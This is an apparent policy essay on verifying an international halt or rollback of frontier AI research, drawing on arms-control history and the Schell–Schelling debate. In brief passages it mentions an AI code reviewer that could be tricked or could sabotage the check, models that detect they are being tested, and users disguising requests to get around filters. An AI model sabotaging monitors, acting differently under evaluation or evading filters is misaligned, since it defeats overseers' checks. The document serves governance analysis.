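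Safety research is hard to separate from capability research. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. A regulator would have had trouble classifying that work. Under the draft, officials would rule on doubtful cases and revise the definitions as the field changed. That would settle disputes but give a few officials great power over AI research.

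In his June 2026 paper on verifying such restrictions, Scher deliberately does not specify what a ban should cover, though its scope affects how well his methods would work. Inspectors could check a ban on all new training with sensors that recognise training, but such a ban would also stop medical models. A narrower ban would allow more research, but inspectors would have to understand what each experiment was for.

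Scher and colleagues hope that a ban would do negligible harm outside AI, although they concede that it might have to be fairly broad within the field. Their hope seems optimistic, because a more efficient way to train a drug-discovery model might work for general-purpose models too. The ban could therefore reach scientists who have no interest in frontier AI.

### Whom would inspectors have to watch?

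Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with good security and its own hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might do more than the rules allowed, although such companies generally obey the law. Academics and others with few resources might continue their research out of conviction. Their progress would probably be slow unless they found an entirely new approach.

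Scher uses the draft treaty's estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of relevant researchers. The estimate is based on rough counts. The leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Counting everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI would raise the total to millions or tens of millions.

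Most of these people would probably stop if their work became a crime, because they would fear punishment and investors would withdraw. Scher speculatively estimates that effort would fall to 1–10% of its former level, though this depends on how credible enforcement is.

Even at the upper end of that estimate, 10% of the former effort, progress would be much slower if its speed falls in proportion to effort. A threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.12-fold (3^0.1), and a cheat with 16 chips would need about 39 years instead of six to rebuild a 2025 frontier model. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers often duplicate each other's work and the most determined would be the last to stop. A government could also order its own scientists to break the ban, and they would have no reason to fear its courts.

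### Six of Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, would help prevent breaches but not detect them.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, stings |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, registration of plans, tests of models |
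| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of what people ask models to do |
| Stopping the spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Security for weights, unpublished methods and data |

Interviews are among the easiest verification methods to start. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would question people who used to do restricted research or work on something closely related. An official from the researcher's own country could sit in to prevent misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. If two inspectors spent half a day a year with each of 10,000 researchers, the interviews would require only about 45 full-time inspectors.

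Getting honest answers would be harder. Someone in a secret state project would have rehearsed, and the official in the room would remind them of the penalty for talking. Scher includes lie detectors on his list, but notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening, even though the CIA and the National Security Agency use them to test all their staff. Barnett notes that researchers could also move to a country that refused to cooperate.

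Regular interviews and employment checks would put thousands of scientists under surveillance because of what they know. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors would keep as much personal information confidential as possible, and that governments can offer incentives as well as penalties. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work. A similar fund might give AI researchers a reason to stay in touch with the inspectors.

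Full-time auditors could watch the work inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who stays for years learns what is normal and gets to know the staff. But AI engineers change their code constantly, whereas a power plant does much the same thing every day. Few auditors would understand the code as well as the people who wrote it, and any who did could also take a company's secrets to its rivals.

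Scher ranks AI-assisted code review first among the measures for declared organisations. An AI system would read all of an organisation's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only whether something looked like restricted research. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. The inspectors would need to know that the system had read everything, that nobody had tricked it and that it was not sabotaging the check. Because an engineer could also write forbidden code on a private laptop, Scher suggests monitoring software on work devices, and even secure workplaces without personal phones. Most academics, unlike people with security clearances, are not used to such rules.

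Software that reads everything a scientist writes could serve a government in many other ways. Scher warns that, without safeguards, the mechanisms he proposes could help governments repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues answer the broader charge of authoritarianism by saying that the alternative is for perhaps one to ten people to control superintelligence. This answer will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is coming soon. Their practical proposals are more useful. They would limit each authority to a narrow purpose, put several countries in control and make the rules transparent.

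A ban could also require organisations to register their research plans in advance, as American institutions already must for experiments on people and for clinical trials. Registration would mainly catch honest mistakes, since deliberate cheats would not register, although a cheat who was caught could no longer plead ignorance. Reviewers would also struggle to predict where research will lead. The inventors of the transformer were working on machine translation, so a reviewer in 2017 might well have approved their plan as research on a specific application.

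A cheat might find a new method on a few hidden chips but would want a large cluster to exploit it. Inspectors, who would already be monitoring large clusters, would also require the code for each training run there and check that it used no new methods relevant to frontier AI. The draft treaty suggests a list of approved methods for the medium-sized runs it would allow. Scher gives no precedent for checking code in this way.

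Inspectors would need a record of existing methods, including those that companies have never published, to recognise a new one. A company could give inspectors a hash of all its code at the start, then reveal part of the code to prove that a disputed method was old. Inspectors would still miss methods used only on hidden chips and would struggle to spot improvements in training data.

Finally, inspectors could test the models. If an agreement had frozen both compute and methods, new models should be little better than old ones, and an unexplained gain would suggest a breach. Government institutes already test models before release, so the basic skills exist. But inspectors would need the cheat to hand over the model, and researchers cannot predict well how much a given change in training should improve a model. Newer models are also more likely to detect that they are being tested. Scher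 concludes that a surprising score could justify an investigation but could not prove a breach.

Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban on AI research, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best tools against secret projects, and automated review the best for declared organisations. He considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. He presented the paper at a workshop as early work, and some of its mechanisms still need substantial development.

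His catalogue is strongest against established companies, which are probably the least likely of his three violators to cheat. A state could classify its programme, and Barnett notes that governments that won't let inspectors into military data centres may keep them out of secret research programmes too. An honest government that kept inspectors out would look the same from outside as one that was cheating.

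### A law that made ideas secret

The closest precedent for controlling ideas is American nuclear law. Ordinary secrecy rules cover information that an official has classified, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call this "born secret". The rule can apply to someone who works out a design alone, without seeing a government file.

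In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, tested the rule by trying to publish an article describing the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. It wanted to show that government secrecy was ineffective and stifled debate. The writer, Howard Morland, was a freelancer who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He worked out the design after spending six months visiting weapons plants and interviewing staff, with official permission. The editors sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department offered to help rewrite the secret passages, the magazine refused, and the government sued.

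In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and move faster. He reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, but a wrong ruling against the government might lead to nuclear war, which nobody could undo. As far as he knew, no American court had stopped a publication in this way before.

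Physicists disagreed about whether there was still a secret to protect. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, testified for the government that the public literature did not contain the design. He had been on the other side of such a dispute in 1950, when *Scientific American* burned 3,000 copies of an issue at the government's request because of an article he had written. According to Morland in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*, Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, became the star witness for the defence.

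The order lasted about six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. Scientists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator to complain that the government's own court papers had effectively confirmed Morland's design. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers then published it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed another letter, from a computer programmer explaining what he had deduced from public sources. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

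The US government's lawsuit delayed Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, but it could not silence everyone else who had worked out the design. It also confirmed that Morland was largely right. A regulator that banned a particular training method would likewise show that the method works.

A similar rule for AI would face greater difficulties. Bomb design had been secret from the beginning, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for decades. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before publication, which American courts are very reluctant to allow. They think the constitutional right to free speech probably protects algorithms but not weights, so the government might be able to restrict models more easily than the ideas behind them. MIRI announced the analysis in *Constitutional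 Law and AI Governance* (2025) and described it as a starting point for future work, because the subject lies outside its team's expertise.

Secrecy could also hinder verification. An engineer who reports a forbidden method usually has to describe it. German courts in the 1920s and 1930s treated people who exposed illegal rearmament as traitors. A secrecy law for AI would need an explicit exemption for reports to inspectors.

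### When AI systems do the research

Researchers already use AI to speed up AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a disagreement about what this means. Some observers see the first stages of AI that improves itself, while others compare it to replacing paper with spreadsheets. Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will probably be doing a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it.

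If AI agents could do AI research, interviews and employment checks would be much less useful, because they depend on new methods coming from a limited number of experts. A secret project could use agents instead, which are harder to find than human researchers, and fewer people would know enough to inform on it.

On the other hand, research done by AI systems can leave much better records than human thought, because the operator can store every prompt, draft and command. Software could search these records on declared chips for restricted research, much as AI companies already screen requests for work on biological weapons. Scher thinks companies could easily add AI research to their forbidden uses, but would find it very hard to prove to outside inspectors that they were screening everything.

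He also argues that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people. That is true of agents working on their own, but the same monitoring would also have to cover ordinary customers' conversations. Some users would disguise forbidden research, as they already disguise other requests to get around existing filters.

Another option is to keep new models from becoming good at AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score poorly on tests of AI research. This would not affect capable models already in circulation, and a poor score is only weak evidence that a model is bad at AI research.

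Screening also works only on chips that inspectors know about. While research depends on human experts, a secret project needs both experts and chips, and inspectors can look for either. Once AI can do the research, the project no longer needs experts, and it needs few chips. Inspectors would then have to find very small clusters, which a ban on research was supposed to make unnecessary.

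## Would an agreement hold if every party could rebuild?

After a rollback, every party could rebuild what it had given up, and each would know this about the others. Nuclear strategists have long argued over whether an agreement would be stable under these conditions. In the two best-known answers, the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that the shared ability to rebuild would deter cheating, while the economist Thomas Schelling argued that it would set off a race to rebuild in every crisis.

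### Schell's argument: nobody would gain by cheating

The idea that an agreement could hold because every party could rebuild goes back to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, according to Ford (2010) in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*. The report was an American plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in, so the planners wanted to spread the plants among the main powers so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others could do the same.

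Schell developed the idea in *The Abolition* (1984):

1. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons.
2. Governments could still abolish the weapons, while agreeing to stay ready to make them again.
3. If one country began to rearm, the countries it threatened would rearm too.
4. The cheat would end up in something like the old balance of terror, having gained nothing.
5. Since every government could foresee this, none would have a reason to start.

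Schell argued that after nuclear abolition, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". In a review, McFarlane (1984) called the added time the valuable part of the idea, because abolition would leave the world months from annihilation instead of a moment.

Schell hoped that countries could rearm in about a month. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, replied in The New York Review of Books that a country that had scrapped everything could not rearm that fast. Later writers proposed keeping more of the weapon. In 1997 Michael Mazarr described "virtual" arsenals, in which countries would store warheads apart from missiles and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. According to Ford, the United States has already adopted a milder version. It justified cutting its stockpile partly by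 its capacity to make more warheads.

### Schelling's argument: everybody would race

Schelling had once asked whether Switzerland had an army. He answered that it didn't really, but that it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. To him, "having the bomb" meant having a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, used this to attack the case for abolition:

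1. A government could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a refrigerator, and only a whistleblower would be likely to expose it.
2. A responsible government would keep some for emergencies, and would have to assume that others had done so too.
3. If a major war looked likely, they would all hurry to rebuild.
4. The first to finish could destroy its rivals' laboratories and factories, or threaten to unless they surrendered.
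5. Every government would therefore feel pressure to move first, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

Schelling thought the result would be "a nervous world", in which a dozen countries kept plans for rebuilding on a hair trigger.

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, answered that a handful of bombs can destroy cities but not defeat armies, so the first to rebuild would gain less than Schelling feared. He added that governments would not have agreed to abolition unless they already believed this. The second point is weaker, because a later government might not share the belief.

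In the Carnegie Endowment's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009), George Perkovich and James Acton found a practical flaw in Schell's plan. Countries would have to let inspectors into their weapons factories, which would reveal where the factories were. An enemy could then destroy them before their owners could spread the work across other sites. Perkovich and Acton also worried that a government might provoke a race by rebuilding just to show resolve. For similar reasons, the British defence expert Michael Quinlan preferred a few small arsenals to a world with only virtual ones.

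### What would the first to rebuild an AI gain?

Both arguments depend on how far ahead the first to rebuild would get. A simple formula gives the length of its lead:

lead = w + r − c

- w is the time from the start of the cheating until the rival notices and begins to rebuild.
- r is the time the rival needs to rebuild.
- c is the time the cheat needs.

If both sides need the same time, r and c cancel out, and the lead is simply the time the rival took to notice and react. Suppose that takes 60 days. Using the rebuilding times for a 2025 frontier model, the formula gives:

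| The cheat has | The rival has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, code and data | The same | Cheat leads by 60 days |
| A hidden copy | 10,000 chips, code and data | Cheat leads by about 205 days |
| A hidden copy | A hidden copy | Cheat leads by 60 days |
| 10,000 chips, code and data | 100,000 chips, code and data | Rival finishes 71 days earlier |

The last row supports Schell, because a party with plenty of chips could overtake a cheat that had few. The second row supports Schelling, because a government that deleted every copy would be more than six months behind one that hadn't. It would therefore have a strong reason to keep a copy just in case, and a memory card is even easier to hide than plutonium.

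Unlike building a bomb, loading a hidden AI model takes only hours and gives no outward sign. A government would not have to wait for a crisis to do it, and its rival might never find out. The agreement may therefore be more likely to fail quietly, with both sides keeping copies while it remains in force on paper.

The value of a 60- or 205-day lead is uncertain. A party that restored a deleted model would regain only the private models' lead of three to seven months over the best open-weight ones. Companies have taken such leads from each other several times since 2023, and none has gained lasting control over the rest. Such a lead looks much less decisive than a nuclear monopoly. But if the restored model could speed up AI research enough, its owner's lead might keep growing, and Schelling's fear would be justified. A model that was very good at hacking might also attack a rival's data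 centres directly, which is close to what he imagined.

Defences would reduce the advantage of moving first. Wieseltier (1985) recounts in *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* that Schell wanted missile defences to follow nuclear abolition. The AI equivalent would be to fix software vulnerabilities before a rollback, while the best models were still available to find them.

### Could everyone's chips be slowed equally?

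An agreement could also lengthen the race to rebuild by making chips slower to restart. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, operators would have to switch off chips whenever inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing. Inspectors could also limit the chips' speed or memory bandwidth.

Chips that are only switched off can be running again within hours. Moving them into storage would add time, though perhaps not much. xAI said that its first 100,000-chip cluster, built in 2024, began training 19 days after the first rack arrived. Storage would help more by making a restart easier to detect, since inspectors would see the chips leave the warehouse. That would shorten w, which is the whole lead in a race between equals. But customers couldn't use the stored chips.

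The same rule would affect countries differently. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that China has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing power. That is far more than the 100,000 chips that could retrain a 2025 frontier model in two weeks, so both China and the United States could quickly return to the old level. The American advantage would matter afterwards, when each side tried to go further. China might therefore see an agreement that left everyone's chips intact as preserving American superiority.

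Consolidating chips in declared buildings makes the chips easier to inspect but also gives an enemy a list of targets, the same problem that Perkovich and Acton found in Schell's plan.

### Inspection can reassure a rival or arm it

Governments have signed few arms control agreements, although arms races are expensive for everyone. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but what they see may help their government attack it. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure one side and be safe for the other to allow, and sometimes no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

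The size of the gap depends on the technology. According to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared missiles with biological weapons. Missile silos are large, fixed and visible from above, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, and an inspector has to enter a working factory full of commercial secrets to find out which.

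Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, puts AI data centres between the two. The buildings are easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, train models and analyse intelligence. An inspector checking how the chips are used might learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites work for the military. Inspectors verifying a rollback might also get close to the model weights, and anyone who copied them would spread the capability the agreement was meant to remove.

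Checks that reveal only hashes, or only whether a re-run matched, are meant to verify compliance without exposing secrets. Daley doubts that anyone has yet shown they would work against a determined state. Even harmless-looking records could reveal secrets when combined with satellite images and hiring data, and a rival could store them until it had better AI to analyse them. He expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt about its compliance, and the other side demands more access.

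Baker is more optimistic and thinks that, with enough preparation, the secrecy problems of AI verification could become no worse than those of disclosing nuclear sites. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and nearly all countries disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. The comparison works well for the location of a data centre but less well for logs of what the chips did, which may reveal how a company builds its models.

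Politics affects how much access countries accept. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The 1991 START treaty scored highest, at 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, although biological weapons could also kill huge numbers of people. Three of the top four were between Washington and Moscow, and each could demand from the other the access it granted. The scores depend on how the researchers weighted each feature, but the pattern suggests that strict inspections would be easier to negotiate between the United States and China than among all countries.

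### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven, down from 20 in 1960. The two governments also disagreed about procedures, and they never resolved these differences. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where checking would have required inspectors.

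No expert could have settled the number of inspections, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose instruments recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year, five of which were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 20% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 42% chance. Inspectors could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But seismologists could not tell a government whether 20% was too little or 42% was enough, because that depended on how much harm a few secret tests could do and on how much the government feared Soviet spying or wanted a treaty.

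The usual American standard for verification also depends on what governments consider significant. In 1988 the negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. A good inspection system might meet that standard for a retraining run that takes months. No system could meet it for a hidden copy of the model, unless governments decided that a few months' lead was not significant.

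Opponents can also exploit the choice of a standard. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that someone could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but difficult, and the two sides assumed different levels of difficulty. Daley expects the same argument over limits on computing power, where opponents could present every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. He recommends that independent teams test evasion methods before negotiating positions harden, and publish how uncertain their results are.

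### A warning, a brake or a halt

Daley prefers an agreement that is much less demanding than a rollback. The United States and China could each train whatever they liked, but they would declare any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it, so each would have warning of what the other was doing. He thinks this is more plausible than a limit on capability because neither side would have to stop. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would still refuse, because warning its rival would put that lead at risk.

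In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, the former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants the two countries to agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. Specified kinds of development would slow or pause when the signs appeared. She thinks this requires confidence, which inspections can supply, rather than trust.

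Whether inspections are enough to sustain an agreement depends on how much a government gains by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose the government values mutual restraint at 3, a race at 1, and restraint while its rival races at 0. If racing alone is worth 2, the government does better by holding back when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to comply, and inspections can provide that much confidence. If racing alone is worth 4, the government does better by racing whatever its rival does, and inspections help only if cheating brings a penalty.

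Scher and colleagues argue that a country that raced alone would be worse off for it, because superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including that country's own people. They therefore consider a worldwide halt necessary, and they think control of the chip supply makes it feasible. If governments shared this view of superintelligence, they would have little reason to break the agreement. But a government might still think it could safely rebuild an old model without going on to build superintelligence.

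Sceptics doubt that every party would keep the rules. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that the United States avoids acting on violations to protect the arms control process, and goes on complying long after its opponents have stopped. On this view, any halt favours whoever cheats. The Allies' inaction in the 1920s fits this argument. So does the fact that the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but did not leave the treaty until 2019.

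That case also shows that detection can work. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which caught the few serious attempts at cheating. The sceptics' argument is mainly about what happens after cheating is detected. A five-year delay is tolerable for a missile that takes years to deploy in numbers, but AI would go through several generations of models in that time.

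### What happens when someone is caught?

Under the *Tentative Draft*, a country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The treaty's council could also order a challenge inspection, and the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Officials could meanwhile search anyone leaving the site. Each country could face at most 20 such inspections a year, so inspectors would need good tips about where to look.

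If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, it could recommend "protective actions", which include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These actions could also be used against countries that had never signed the agreement.

Such threats might deter a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. The later draft's council starts with only these two countries, so if either were accused of a violation, it would help judge its own case.

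Perkovich and Acton considered automatic penalties, with proof of cheating leading to sanctions without a vote. They doubted that governments would agree, because each would fear a false accusation, and those with investments in a powerful violator would fear retaliation. Perkovich and Acton had more hope for rules on withdrawal. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty while in breach of it. A treaty could forbid this and keep equipment supplied under it open to inspection after a country leaves. An AI agreement could apply the same inspection rule to chips, though a country determined to leave could still expel the inspectors.

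Daley suggests milder steps that would be easier to use, starting with extra inspections and then suspending access to each other's markets. These steps would have to begin while the forbidden training was still running. He writes that once the model exists and someone has copied it, the inspectors' findings come too late to serve as a warning.

If a great power broke the agreement and ignored every penalty, the others could respond only by rebuilding too. In *The Power of Abolition*, Jonathan Schell conceded that if Russia cheated on a ban on nuclear weapons, nobody could stop it except by rearming. To make that less dangerous, Schelling had suggested that the parties could negotiate a "rearmament agreement", under which each would build a small deterrent and the existing inspectors would check that nobody built more.

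A supervised restart might suit AI better than nuclear weapons. Inspectors would already be in the data centres, and the parties could agree in advance which models each side could restore and how many chips it could use. A government that expected a supervised restart would have less reason to rush into a secret one. The plan would work only if the party that cheated let the inspectors stay and had not already gained a large lead from its hidden model.
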